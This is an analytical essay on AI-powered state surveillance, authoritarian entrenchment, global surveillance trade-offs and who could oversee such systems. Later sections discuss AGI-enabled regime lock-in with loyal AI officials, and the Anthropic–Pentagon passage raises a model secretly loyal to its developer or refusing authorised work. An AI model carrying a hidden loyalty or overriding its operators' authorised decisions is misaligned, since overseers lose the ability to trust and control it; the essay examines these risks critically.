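*How AI is Powering Transnational Repression* (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026) argues that governments use AI to monitor and intimidate critics who have moved abroad, and that many of those critics censor themselves as a result. It doesn't measure how many. It also notes that this kind of repression existed before AI, but AI has made it faster and cheaper.

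Russia has used surveillance to punish even very small acts of protest. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) describes a pensioner in Astrakhan who wrote "No to War" on buildings in red marker. Police identified him from surveillance footage, and he received three years of restricted freedom. A 15-year-old girl got 70 hours of compulsory labour for writing the name of the dead opposition leader Alexei Navalny on a bus stop in a district that anti-extremism officers were monitoring. Before cameras, few people would have expected the police to find the author of a short slogan. Wide reporting of a few such cases could deter many people from similar protests, but no one has counted how many.

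### Governments that fell or gave way anyway

East Germany's government collapsed in 1989 despite the Stasi. On 9 October, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces let them pass. The Stasi knew that people were discontented, but the government lost power because neither it nor the Soviet Union would shoot protesters.

More recent governments have had much better technology. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against the government's strict Covid controls, some holding up blank sheets of paper to mock censorship. Police later used phone data and cameras to track down participants. But the cameras had not prevented the protests, and within weeks the government dropped most of the controls. Sheikh Hasina's government in Bangladesh had an agency for intercepting communications, and a student-led uprising still drove her from the country in August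 2024. Young protesters brought down Nepal's government in September 2025, days after it had banned most social media.

These cases show that surveillance is not enough to save a government, but they are weak evidence that it doesn't help. Surveillance can improve a government's chances of survival even if some governments that use it fall, and neither Bangladesh nor Nepal had anything close to China's coverage. Measuring how much surveillance helps would require comparing the survival rates of governments that had it with those of similar governments that did not. The comparison of 21 countries with 23 is an attempt at this, but it is too small to settle the question.

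Surveillance is also very hard to separate from the rest of a police state. Xu (2021), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, studied an earlier Chinese system, the Golden Shield, which gave police digital records on the population before face recognition became common. Local governments that adopted it then spent more on public security, arrested more political activists, and provided fewer public services.

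According to Xu, surveillance can lead to more arrests rather than simply replace older forms of repression. A government that doesn't know who its opponents are has to keep everyone reasonably content, for example by building schools and clinics. Once it can identify them, it can arrest a few people and save the money. This makes the effect of surveillance larger but harder to isolate, because the software doesn't stop a protest by itself, though an arrest might not have happened without it.

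### Surveillance in democracies

In 2025 and 2026, the most politically charged uses of AI surveillance in the United States were in immigration enforcement. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations, agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for software to help it choose people to deport and track whether they had left. Its officers also began using a phone app that checks the faces of people on the street against government databases. *The global net* (Anna, 2026) notes that the government has been testing AI surveillance at the Mexican border since 2018.

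ICE also benefited from cameras sold by Flock Safety, a company with which it had no contract. Flock sells number-plate readers to police departments, businesses and residents' associations in more than 6,000 American cities. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local police had searched the network more than 4,000 times for federal agencies or with a possible immigration purpose. According to Sania and colleagues, such informal sharing lets federal agencies get around state laws that limit the use of this data.

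Flock is one of six systems that Sania and colleagues compared, from the original idea to daily use, to find out which features help governments act in authoritarian ways:

| System | Official purpose | What investigators reported | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlimmeCheck (Amsterdam) | Detecting welfare fraud | It wrongly flagged foreign applicants more often | City dismantled it after bias audits |
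| Face recognition vans (UK) | Finding suspects | Officers have wide discretion and procedures vary | Expanding |
| Flock Safety (US) | Reading number plates for police and private customers | Users give vague reasons for searches | Expanding |
| Lavender (Israel) | Choosing military targets in Gaza | Analysts spent about 20 seconds checking each target | Reportedly no longer in use |
| IJOP (China) | Security in Xinjiang | Officials used it to intern Uyghurs | Expanding |
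| Sfera (Russia) | Paying by face on the Moscow metro | Police used it to detain protesters | Expanding |

In both democracies and autocracies, governments reuse data that people gave for other purposes, and human checks are mostly a formality. For example, Moscow introduced Sfera as a quick way to pay fares, but by 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 residents over protests. Some people who had joined earlier protests also reported being arrested shortly before public holidays, when no protest was planned.

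Sania and colleagues conclude that the type of regime does not determine whether a system enables authoritarian practices. Their comparison supports the narrower claim that democracies can build systems with some of the same dangerous features. The researchers looked only for features that enable abuse and left those that restrain it for future work. They also chose systems that were already well documented in public, and controversial systems tend to be the best documented. Six cases selected this way are poor evidence of how common the problem is.

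Their own results suggest that the type of regime matters once something goes wrong. Outsiders audited the Dutch and British systems, and Amsterdam shut its system down. The authorities in Xinjiang never published the results of their pilot. A false suspicion of welfare fraud can ruin someone's life, but it is very different from a year in a camp without trial.

British police are using live face recognition in more places. Anna lists its use at a Premier League football match in October 2026 and a plan to cover Oxford Street, London's main shopping street, by December. The same newsletter cites a report that police in India, also an electoral democracy, used face recognition to arrest people on their way to protests. Arresting people before they reach a protest is much closer to Moscow's use of the technology than to London's.

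The campaign group Privacy International concludes in its *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology* (2026) that such technologies are eroding human rights in both democratic and authoritarian countries. There is strong evidence that they harm individuals, but much less that they have helped an elected government stay in power. Beraja and colleagues found no decline in the quality of elections in mature democracies that bought Chinese AI, but their data stop in 2021, before the immigration uses described above.

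### Language models in state monitoring

Most of this evidence concerns systems that match faces or search databases. Language models could let surveillance systems also interpret what people write and what is happening in a video, and governments have started to show interest in this.

In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset of about 133,000 pieces of text, prepared to train a language model to flag politically sensitive posts. The examples included complaints about corrupt local police. Older censorship software looked for forbidden words, which people avoided by using jokes and nicknames. A language model is much more likely to detect these indirect references.

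OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had banned a user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a tool to track the travel of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people. The tool would have compared transport bookings with police records. OpenAI had no evidence that anybody built it, so the case shows only that the user wanted such a tool.

Radio Tavisupleba's *სათვალთვალო კამერები ხელოვნური ინტელექტით* reports that the street-cleaning service in Tbilisi, Georgia, sought cameras with a vision-language model, which can describe a scene in words. An operator could ask for a young man in a red raincoat and get the relevant video. The specification also covered crowd density and people who linger in one place. The tender failed, but the requested features would be more useful for policing a demonstration than for finding illegal rubbish dumps.

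Companies such as OpenAI can detect some of this activity because the models run on their computers. They cannot do so when a government downloads a model and runs it on its own computers. Global Voices notes that Chinese developers release many of their models openly, so anyone can modify them. If a police force used one of these models, no outside company could cut off its access, and the public would probably learn about it only from a leak or a procurement notice.

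None of these reports measures an effect on unrest, arrests or the survival of a government. Researchers needed several years to collect enough data to study face recognition in China, and the use of language models for surveillance is newer.

### From one country to the whole world

The evidence from individual countries supports the fear that a global system would entrench control more strongly than the hope that it would prevent catastrophic attacks. A protest needs thousands of people, most of whom have jobs and families to lose, so a government can weaken it by frightening a fraction of them. The people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual are much harder to frighten, and some of them could act alone. None of these studies tested whether AI surveillance can prevent a rare attack by a determined individual.

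The spread of AI surveillance has not brought a single global system much closer. Nigeria and Moscow, for example, each use their cameras for their own policing. To connect such systems, governments that distrust each other would have to share their most sensitive data. But these governments have a growing number of cameras and trained staff, which would make a global system quicker to build if they agreed to cooperate or if one power forced them to.

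People outside a country can also expose its surveillance system. Journalists abroad published the Xinjiang documents, and Uyghurs who had left the country testified about the camps. Chinese police could not easily reach those journalists or stop people from reading their reports. If one authority ran the surveillance everywhere, a leaker would have no foreign newspaper to send the files to and nowhere to flee. The studies of national systems therefore probably understate how much control a global system would give its owner, though by how much is guesswork.

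Even a national surveillance system might contribute to harm on a global scale. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) suggests that existing AI could make a catastrophe more likely without directly causing one, including through surveillance that gives states more power over their citizens. For example, a government that has silenced its critics may learn too late about a dangerous laboratory or a failing reactor. The paper offers this as a hypothesis and does not estimate the size of the effect. If the hypothesis is right, surveillance that a government builds to protect itself could add to the dangers that global surveillance is meant to prevent.

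## Could the control become permanent?

Even a thorough police state can fall, as East Germany's did. War, resistance and failed succession have typically brought down totalitarian states, according to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a career-advice profile by 80,000 Hours. A totalitarian state tries to control almost every part of life, whereas an authoritarian one mostly tries to keep political power. Splits among the rulers and a loss of belief in the system have also ended regimes. Global surveillance would protect a government much better against revolt than against a bad choice of successor.

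### What has ended earlier regimes

Foreign armies ended Nazi rule in Germany in 1945 and Khmer Rouge rule in Cambodia in 1979. A government that ruled the whole world would have no foreign army to fear, with or without surveillance, because it would have no rival states.

Surveillance helps most directly against revolt. In China, face recognition already seems to reduce protest, though it has not ended it.

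Dictators have more to fear from their own colleagues than from popular uprisings. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, popular uprisings 32 and foreign intervention 16. A coup often replaces the dictator but leaves the regime in place, so coups end regimes less often than these figures suggest. Surveillance would make coups harder to organise, unless the plotters ran the surveillance system themselves.

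Surveillance is less useful when a ruler dies. The Spanish dictator Francisco Franco supervised the education of Juan Carlos from the age of ten and named him as his successor in 1969. After Franco died in 1975, Juan Carlos helped to dismantle the dictatorship, and Spain held free elections in 1977. Franco had observed his heir closely for decades without learning what he would do. Juan Carlos may not have known himself for much of that time, and surveillance cannot detect a decision that a person has not yet made.

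### Caplan's argument

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, thinks that totalitarian regimes could have lasted much longer than they did. In "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Ćirković, he points out that Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and lost power only through military defeat. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Communist rule was very secure while both men starved millions of people, and the reforms came later, when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan concludes that totalitarian rule ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it.

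He thinks they changed their minds largely because freer and richer countries existed alongside their own. Party officials were the most likely to see those countries for themselves, and many lost faith in their own system. A regime can cut off contact with the outside world, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it then learns little from other countries and falls behind them. Eventually a rival may be able to conquer it at little risk.

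The officials of a totalitarian world government would have no better society to compare their own with, and its economy and science could stagnate without any rival overtaking it. Caplan thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's novel *1984*, would also be more stable than the twentieth-century world was.

This argument depends on very few cases, and Caplan counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one. North Korea fits the argument less well now than when he wrote. Its rulers have handed power from father to son twice, and the state, founded in 1948, has now lasted longer than the Soviet Union did. He expected isolation to work for a few generations before stronger neighbours overwhelmed the regime, but North Korea's nuclear weapons make it dangerous to conquer, however poor it is.

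Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years, and then last for 1,000 years or more, at 5 per cent. He also gave estimates for particular circumstances:

| If this happens | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same technology arrives, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
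| The number of independent countries does not fall over the next 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

By his estimates, the danger is 250 times as great with one country as with at least as many countries as today. If those were the only two possibilities, his overall figure of 5 per cent would imply that he saw about a one in five chance of a single world state. The 25 per cent could also include cases where a totalitarian conqueror created the single state, so it doesn't strictly measure the danger of a peaceful union. But Caplan thinks world government will come about democratically or not at all, so this probably makes little difference to his figure.

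He admits that the estimates involve guesswork, but says explicit numbers at least make clear which risks someone considers greater. In a 2008 Econlib blog post, he wrote that a world totalitarian order is probably more likely than most people think.

### Would better surveillance make a regime last longer?

Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarianism last longer. The Soviet Union after Stalin already kept people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. In his view, the real threat to the regime came from secret sceptics inside the party, whom cameras would do little to expose. He worries more about brain scans that could find such people, drugs or genetic selection that could make the population docile, and medicine that could keep a ruler alive indefinitely.

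He may be underestimating what constant monitoring could reveal. Mikhail Gorbachev recalled telling his wife, on the night before he became Soviet leader in 1985, that they couldn't go on living like this. They were walking in the garden, where they discussed serious matters because they suspected microphones indoors. A freedom tag would have recorded the conversation. Software that had monitored every senior official for 30 years would have collected far more evidence than the Soviet secret police did.

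False positives also matter much less when a regime is choosing a leader than when it is looking for one plotter among millions of people, because it needs only one loyal successor and can reject most of the candidates. Suppose 20 of 100 candidates are secret sceptics, and the software flags 80 per cent of the sceptics and, wrongly, half of the loyal candidates. If the regime rejects everyone flagged, four sceptics and 40 loyal candidates remain. A successor chosen at random from them has a 9 per cent chance of being a sceptic, instead of 20 per cent.

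If one sceptical leader is enough to end the regime, its chance of surviving ten successions rises from 11 to 39 per cent, which is still far from permanence. With a new ruler every 25 years, lasting 1,000 years would mean surviving 40 successions, and the chance of that is about 2 per cent. The regime would be much more likely to last if its rulers lived for centuries, because it would seldom need a successor.

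### World government as a single point of failure

Bostrom shares some of Caplan's worries. He writes that strong global governance could create a world order with a "single point of failure". If a sufficiently harmful ideology or special interest group captured a world government, political progress could end, because the government might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. A world government would also be further from the people it ruled than national governments are, so it might be more prone to bureaucratic paralysis or to drifting away from the public interest. He adds that universal surveillance could let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. This could happen even under an elected government.

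Nobody could move to another country to escape a world government. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* gives this as a central objection, since people can normally escape bad policies by "voting with their feet". Emigration can also help bring down a regime. About 2.7 million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. When Hungary opened its border with Austria in 1989, tens of thousands more escaped, and the East German government fell within months.

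Bostrom suggested to Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect against a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger lay in what it might become once there were no free countries left. Both could be partly right. A world government might be less likely to turn totalitarian than an average country is and still pose a greater danger, because a country that turns totalitarian today leaves almost 200 others that may not. If a world government's chance of turning totalitarian were one in 1,000 per decade, it would be nearly 10 per cent over 1,000 years.

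They also disagreed about whether a world government could arise without democratic consent. Bostrom thought that a country with a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI might subjugate the rest. Caplan thought it highly implausible that any country could keep such a breakthrough to itself long enough to do so.

However, global surveillance could exist without a single world state. Bostrom says the vulnerable world hypothesis supports only the ability to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation. It gives no reason to make countries agree on taxes, schools or religion. If countries could still differ on everything else, people could compare them and move between them, and most of Caplan's safety valve would survive. It is much less certain that the central authority would keep to so small a role.

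### How AI could keep a regime in place

More recent writing on entrenchment concerns AI far more capable than a surveillance system. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values and to build institutions that competently pursued them for millions, plausibly trillions, of years.

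Digital storage can preserve a regime's values. Suppose the regime keeps ten copies of its founding instructions, each with a 1 per cent chance of damage in any year, and replaces the damaged ones annually. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is one in 10^20. Someone who gained control of every copy could still delete or change them.

The interpretation of a text can change even when its words stay the same. In 1896 the US Supreme Court held that the constitution's guarantee of equal protection allowed racial segregation, and in 1954 it held that the same words forbade segregation in state schools. An AGI that shared the values of a regime's founders could in principle decide new cases as they would have done. If its judgements began to drift, the regime could restore an earlier copy.

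MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, call this paper the best extended discussion of lock-in. They add that a dictator with loyal robot soldiers and AI officials would not have to rely on supporters who can desert him. The regime could save a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies.

They also suggest that advanced AI could make promises binding. Two states might agree to restrict their automated armies and have "treaty bots" enforce the agreement, perhaps indefinitely, even if both came to regret it. New technology might also let people change their own preferences or their children's. A believer, for example, could make it much harder to lose his faith. Rapid technological change could also lead to a global government, either because one power became dominant or because the major powers agreed to it. Without competition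 from other states, its constitution might last an extremely long time.

A narrow system could supply some of these mechanisms in a limited form:

| Mechanism | What narrow AI could do | What would probably need general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding dissidents | Match faces, track movements and search messages for known signs | Understand unfamiliar plots and hidden meanings |
| Loyal force | Fly armed drones on patrol | Plan operations, investigate crimes and maintain its own equipment |
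| Loyal administration | Issue fines and block travel automatically | Do the work of officials throughout the government |
| Preserving values | Apply a fixed list of forbidden acts | Apply the founders' values to cases they never imagined |
| Binding commitments | Impose a set penalty when a sensor detects a breach | Interpret and enforce a complicated treaty |
| Absence of competitors | Help one power to spy on its rivals | Help one power to dominate all the others |

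Narrow AI surveillance would make it more dangerous for people to refuse to cooperate with a government, but the government would still need them to make arrests, repair cameras and choose the next ruler. General AI might remove that need, which is why the strongest claims about permanent control assume general AI.

Surveillance could also work against entrenchment. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that it might expose a group planning a coup. That would help only if someone independent of the rulers could act on the information, since the rulers may be the ones trying to seize more power.

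### Why it might not last

Claims about permanent control are hard to support, even for people who take them seriously. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, a blogger criticized his own essay series, which had suggested that societies shaped by advanced AI might remain stable for billions of years. He called his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and said that no in-depth technical report backed it, though he had linked to some informal notes by Riedel. Riedel's later paper with Finnveden and Shulman partly fills that gap, but it concerns what AGI could make feasible, which a real government might not achieve.

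Small risks add up over long periods. A regime with a 1 per cent chance of falling each year has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century, but only about one chance in 23,000 of surviving for 1,000 years.

Turchin warns that a totalitarian world government might become corrupt without limit and ultimately fail catastrophically. He describes the danger of a "mafia state", whose officials keep the profits of their decisions and leave the losses to the public. They care about staying in power and making money soon, so they plan badly for the future. Surveillance would give them more ways to profit, since an official who can read everyone's secrets can blackmail almost anyone. Still, corruption doesn't always bring a regime down, because a ruler can keep his supporters loyal by sharing the money with them.

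Rulers also make mistakes because people are afraid to tell them the truth. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist. The state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. AI surveillance might reduce this problem, since cameras and satellites could show that a granary was empty. It would reveal less about what people thought, because they would know they were on camera. But a regime can sometimes survive its ignorance, as Mao's did after the famine.

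Technical decay would be a more constant problem. If each freedom tag lasted five years, factories would have to make about 4.5 million a day to replace the old ones. They would also need a steady supply of chips, batteries and network equipment. Caplan's world government could let its armies stagnate because it would have no enemies, but it would still have to maintain the industries behind its surveillance system. A regime that had banned much computing research might struggle to preserve the necessary skills.

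A regime that owns the surveillance system can still face a fight over who inherits it. After Stalin died in March 1953, Lavrentiy Beria took control of the secret police and its files. His colleagues feared him, so they plotted against him and arrested him in June with the army's help. A worldwide system would give whoever controlled it far more power, and each faction would have reason to fear what the others might do with it. Such a struggle could break up the system or leave a more ruthless group in charge of it.

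Turchin's dilemma about advanced AI also makes permanent control less likely. Over several centuries, a regime that relied on narrow AI could lose power because of an unfamiliar disease or weapon, and one that adopted more advanced AI could lose power to that AI. Neither outcome would necessarily free the people under its control. Turchin adds that people fighting a global government might resort to catastrophic terrorism, so resistance could cause the kind of disaster the system was meant to prevent.

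These weaknesses make it unlikely that a regime could rule forever with narrow AI and human officials, but people could still spend their whole lives under it. MacAskill and Moorhouse would count a stable global totalitarian regime as a major challenge even if a successful revolution remained possible but very unlikely.

### Comparing catastrophe with tyranny

Anyone deciding whether to build the system has to compare the catastrophe it might prevent with the tyranny it might make possible. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe without the system and *p′* the chance with it. Let *q* be the chance of entrenched tyranny without the system and *q′* the chance with it. If *C* is the loss from catastrophe and *T* the loss from tyranny, the system is worth having only if:

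(*p* − *p′*) × *C* > (*q′* − *q*) × *T*

The formula leaves out money, privacy and wrongful arrests, all of which would make the test harder to pass. As an illustration, suppose the system cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 2 per cent but raises the chance of tyranny from 1 to 6 per cent. It is then worth having only if 8 × *C* is greater than 5 × *T*, which means that tyranny must be less than 1.6 times as bad as catastrophe. These numbers are invented, and the answer changes a lot with them:

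| Illustrative case | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of tyranny | Tyranny must be less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10% falls to 2% | 1% rises to 6% | 1.6 times as bad |
| The system misses most plotters | 10% falls to 7% | 1% rises to 6% | 0.6 times as bad |
| Controls on materials have already reduced the danger | 4% falls to 2% | 1% rises to 6% | 0.4 times as bad |
| Safeguards prevent most abuse | 10% falls to 2% | 1% rises to 2% | 8 times as bad |

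In the third case, which is easy to overlook, governments could control dangerous materials without watching everyone. They should then count as a benefit only the extra protection that mass surveillance would provide.

How bad tyranny is compared with catastrophe depends largely on whether people can recover from each. Bostrom's threshold for devastation, the death of 15 per cent of humanity, is far below extinction. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people, but its population recovered within about two centuries.

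Suppose a catastrophe kills 15 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people and each victim loses 40 years of life, about 49 billion years in total. Suppose also that a tyranny makes each year of life a tenth less valuable for 8.2 billion people. The tyranny would become 1.6 times as bad as the catastrophe after about 96 years. If it fell sooner, the system in the first example would still be worth having. If it lasted 1,000 years, it would be nearly 17 times as bad, and the system would fail the test by a wide margin. This calculation ignores economic collapse after the catastrophe and anyone the regime killed, so it shows only how much the length of the tyranny matters.

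Extinction is different because it also prevents future generations from existing. A permanent tyranny could be 1.6 times as bad as extinction only if life under it were much worse than no life at all. Caplan thinks an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, but many people have found their lives worth living under terrible governments.

Most disasters that meet Bostrom's threshold would probably fall short of extinction. Suppose one in 20 caused extinction, and permanent tyranny would destroy half the value of the future. Counting only permanent losses, the system in the first example would save 0.4 per cent of the future's value by preventing extinction and lose 2.5 per cent through tyranny, doing about six times as much harm as good. But if only one tyranny in ten were permanent, the expected loss would fall to 0.25 per cent and the system would be worth having. Two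 people who agree on the chances of catastrophe and tyranny could therefore still disagree about the system because they disagree about how often each would be permanent.

Caplan warns that people who believe in a grave danger tend to overestimate it. He says the risk of totalitarianism rises when a large movement thinks that only great sacrifices can prevent disaster, and he worries that exaggerated fears of doom could be used to justify world government. He accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were doomed without decisive action, but thinks the twentieth century showed that moderation and inaction are underrated. This is a good reason to be suspicious of high estimates of *p*, but past false alarms concerned different dangers, so they don't show that a new technology must be safe.

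Bostrom replies that a well-intentioned surveillance project could carry a significant risk of totalitarianism without increasing the overall risk, because it might pre-empt a more dangerous project begun in a crisis. Suppose that without an early system there is a 40 per cent chance that an attack will lead panicked governments to build their own, and a 20 per cent chance that their system will become a tyranny. This adds 8 percentage points to *q*, the chance of tyranny if nobody builds the system now, raising it from 1 to 9 per cent. An early system with a 6 per cent risk of tyranny would then reduce the chances of both catastrophe and tyranny, so it would be worth having however bad tyranny was.

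This works only if the early project prevents the later one. If the system failed to stop an attack, a frightened public might demand that the government expand the system and remove its safeguards. The government could do this within days, whereas building a system from nothing would take years and give opponents time to organise. Later leaders who had not designed the early project would also have to run it with good intentions. Governments could avoid some of these dangers by agreeing on a design and its legal limits in advance without building the network, but they might then have too little time to build it if a threat emerged with short warning.

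## Who would run it, and could safeguards prevent abuse?

Global surveillance is much easier to justify if safeguards can prevent most abuse. Whether they could in practice depends partly on who owns the system, because an owner who can change the rules without anyone else's agreement is not really bound by them.

| Owner | Who could refuse | Who could audit it | Who could seize it |
|---|---|---|---|
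| One state's agencies | Foreign governments strong enough to resist, but few citizens | Courts and legislators, as far as the agencies let them see | The head of government or the agencies' own chiefs |
| National systems under a treaty | Any state willing to bear the penalties | Foreign inspectors and each country's own courts | Each government, within its own borders |
| An international body | Powerful member states | Member states and their experts | A bloc of members, the host country or the staff |
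| Private companies | Managers and staff | Regulators, and outsiders whom the company lets in | A government or a new owner |
| The public at large | Anyone who can stay off camera | Anyone with the time and skill | Whoever runs the network that carries the pictures |

### Governments

Turchin thought an intelligence agency was the most likely owner, and it would also be the hardest for outsiders to check. In a 2018 talk, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, said that staff at the US National Security Agency had a slang word, "LoveInt", for looking up partners and former partners. The agency's inspector general told the Senate in 2013 about 12 cases of deliberate misuse over the previous ten years. That is a tiny number for an agency of about 40,000 people, but several cases came to light only because the employee confessed, and nobody knows how many others went undetected.

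Turchin's "mafia state" would be much worse than a few jealous employees. Its officials could sell exemptions from surveillance, and a group planning mass murder might pay well for the blind spot an exemption would create.

A treaty could instead leave each government in charge of its own cameras, as in the High-tech Panopticon, but getting every country to join would be difficult. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had an independent 98 per cent chance of agreeing, there would be about a 2 per cent chance that all of them would agree. Bostrom warns that holdouts and domestic opposition can delay agreements for decades, and that by the time one reluctant country is ready, another may have changed its mind.

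Bostrom calls a state that declines to take part a delinquent member of the international community and says other states would have grounds for complaint. Without a global authority to compel that state, the others would have to rely on sanctions or force. A dominant power could impose the surveillance system faster, but Bostrom points out that its dominance would already amount to a weak form of global governance.

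He is this strict because he assumes that a single plotter could kill billions. The argument is weaker for lesser dangers. If a country of 5 million people declined to take part, about 0.06 per cent of humanity would be unwatched, and its neighbours could still check travellers and shipments. They would have to check carefully, though, because plotters could move there. Bostrom similarly argues that people with bad intentions can look for a country with lax laboratory rules.

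Treaty inspectors might not protect citizens from their own governments. Foreign governments would want to know whether a country had left gaps in its surveillance, but they would have less reason to object if the country also used it to watch the political opposition. A dictator could tell his critics that the treaty required the cameras.

Turchin would prefer an international owner, a United Nations committee for the prevention of global risks. He thought countries might create one after an obvious but limited danger, such as a pandemic, and that it would then have to become permanent and act everywhere without exceptions. Covid-19 arrived less than two years later. In May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation, members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement that denies the organisation any authority to change national laws or order lockdowns. Governments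 that would not accept such orders after a pandemic that killed millions seem unlikely to let an international committee watch their citizens.

A body strong enough to overrule governments would also be worth seizing. Bostrom suggests that a global institution might keep nuclear weapons in case a state secretly rebuilt an arsenal after disarmament. Whoever captured that institution would get the weapons as well as the surveillance records. The government of the country hosting its computers could also seize them by force. Member states could reduce that danger by dividing control of the system among several countries.

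### When a company refuses

Companies already own many of the cameras, databases and AI models that a surveillance system would use, so they can sometimes refuse to supply them. The most prominent recent test of this is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that during talks over a $200 million contract, Anthropic wanted to keep safeguards against using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected any limits set by a private contractor. It wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

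In 2023 the US Director of National Intelligence released a report confirming that intelligence agencies buy large amounts of commercial data about people, including Americans. Agencies might be able to combine this data into a profile of almost anyone without breaking the law.

The dispute became public in February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide its technology. Days later, President Trump told federal agencies to stop working with the company, and Hegseth labelled it a "supply chain risk".

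Anthropic filed two lawsuits, and the courts ruled differently. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the label temporarily, then permanently on 27 August. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and denied it due process, but said the department was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a "supply chain risk" label that the Pentagon had imposed on Anthropic under a different rule. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges divided two to one. The majority held that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the department considered authorised, and that the company's good intentions made no difference. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and can forbid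 contractors to use it in work for the department. The ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

Neither ruling required Anthropic to help with mass surveillance or prevented the government from getting that help elsewhere. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, notes that the August decision left open the broader question of whether a company's choices about the use of its technology are themselves protected speech. He welcomed the decision but wants Congress to protect privacy by law rather than leave it to private negotiations between the military and an AI company.

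Companies' refusals to build a surveillance system can stop it only if nearly every capable supplier refuses and keeps refusing. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video. The military continued with other suppliers, including Palantir. In 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to build surveillance technology that violated internationally accepted norms. If five companies could do the job and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of declining, the chance that all five would decline is about one in three.

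The appeals court's reasoning also points to a problem with relying on companies. A developer that can train a model to refuse illegal surveillance could also give it a secret loyalty, and a government has good reason not to depend on a system that a private company secretly controls. But a company cannot restrain a government that has full control of the system. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models deployed in national security systems. That eases the worry about sabotage, but it also means the company could not use such access to monitor or stop abuse.

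### If everyone could watch everyone

David Brin, a physicist and novelist, proposed a different restraint in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He expected cameras to become too small and cheap to keep out of public places, so he thought the important question was who could see the pictures. He imagined two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police see the pictures. In the other, any citizen can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters.

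The engineer Steve Mann calls watching from below "sousveillance", from the French word for "under". In a 2003 paper, Mann, Jason Nolan and Barry Wellman described taking wearable cameras into shops and filming the staff. Staff often objected, although the shops were filming their customers.

Mutual transparency can help hold individual officials accountable. In 2020 a 17-year-old filmed the Minneapolis police officer Derek Chauvin kneeling on George Floyd's neck. The police first described Floyd's death as a medical incident, but the video helped convict Chauvin of murder. The conviction also required an independent court willing to try him. In a country without one, the police might have arrested the teenager instead.

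The security expert Bruce Schneier raised a related objection in 2008. If a police officer demands your identity card, he can look you up in a database and detain you. Seeing his card in return gives you far less power. Governments could also use computers to analyse everyone's pictures, but most citizens would have time to look at only a few.

The "ubiquitous transparency" that Turchin suggested would remove the blind spot at the centre of the AI police, but it has another drawback for preventing mass destruction. If anyone can look through any camera, anyone can watch a scientist make a dangerous pathogen and learn how to do it.

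A more limited version would expose only what the operators do. Several Estonian government databases, for example, let people see which officials have looked up their records. A surveillance agency could give people the same information after a delay, to avoid warning suspects during an investigation. This would help catch an employee who spied on his former wife, but not a government that kept some searches out of the log.

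### Searching records without reading them

Garfinkel looks for ways to avoid choosing between privacy and security. His example is a police officer who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb. If she opens it, she sees everything else inside, and if she doesn't, she may miss a bomb. A perfectly accurate sniffer dog would let her open only bags with bombs in them. The bag's owner can also hear whether the dog barked, so the officer can't easily lie about it.

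*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes the general aim as structured transparency. A system has this to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who may know what, when they may know it, and how they may use it. Bostrom says several independent parties should have to give permission before a surveillance system can operate.

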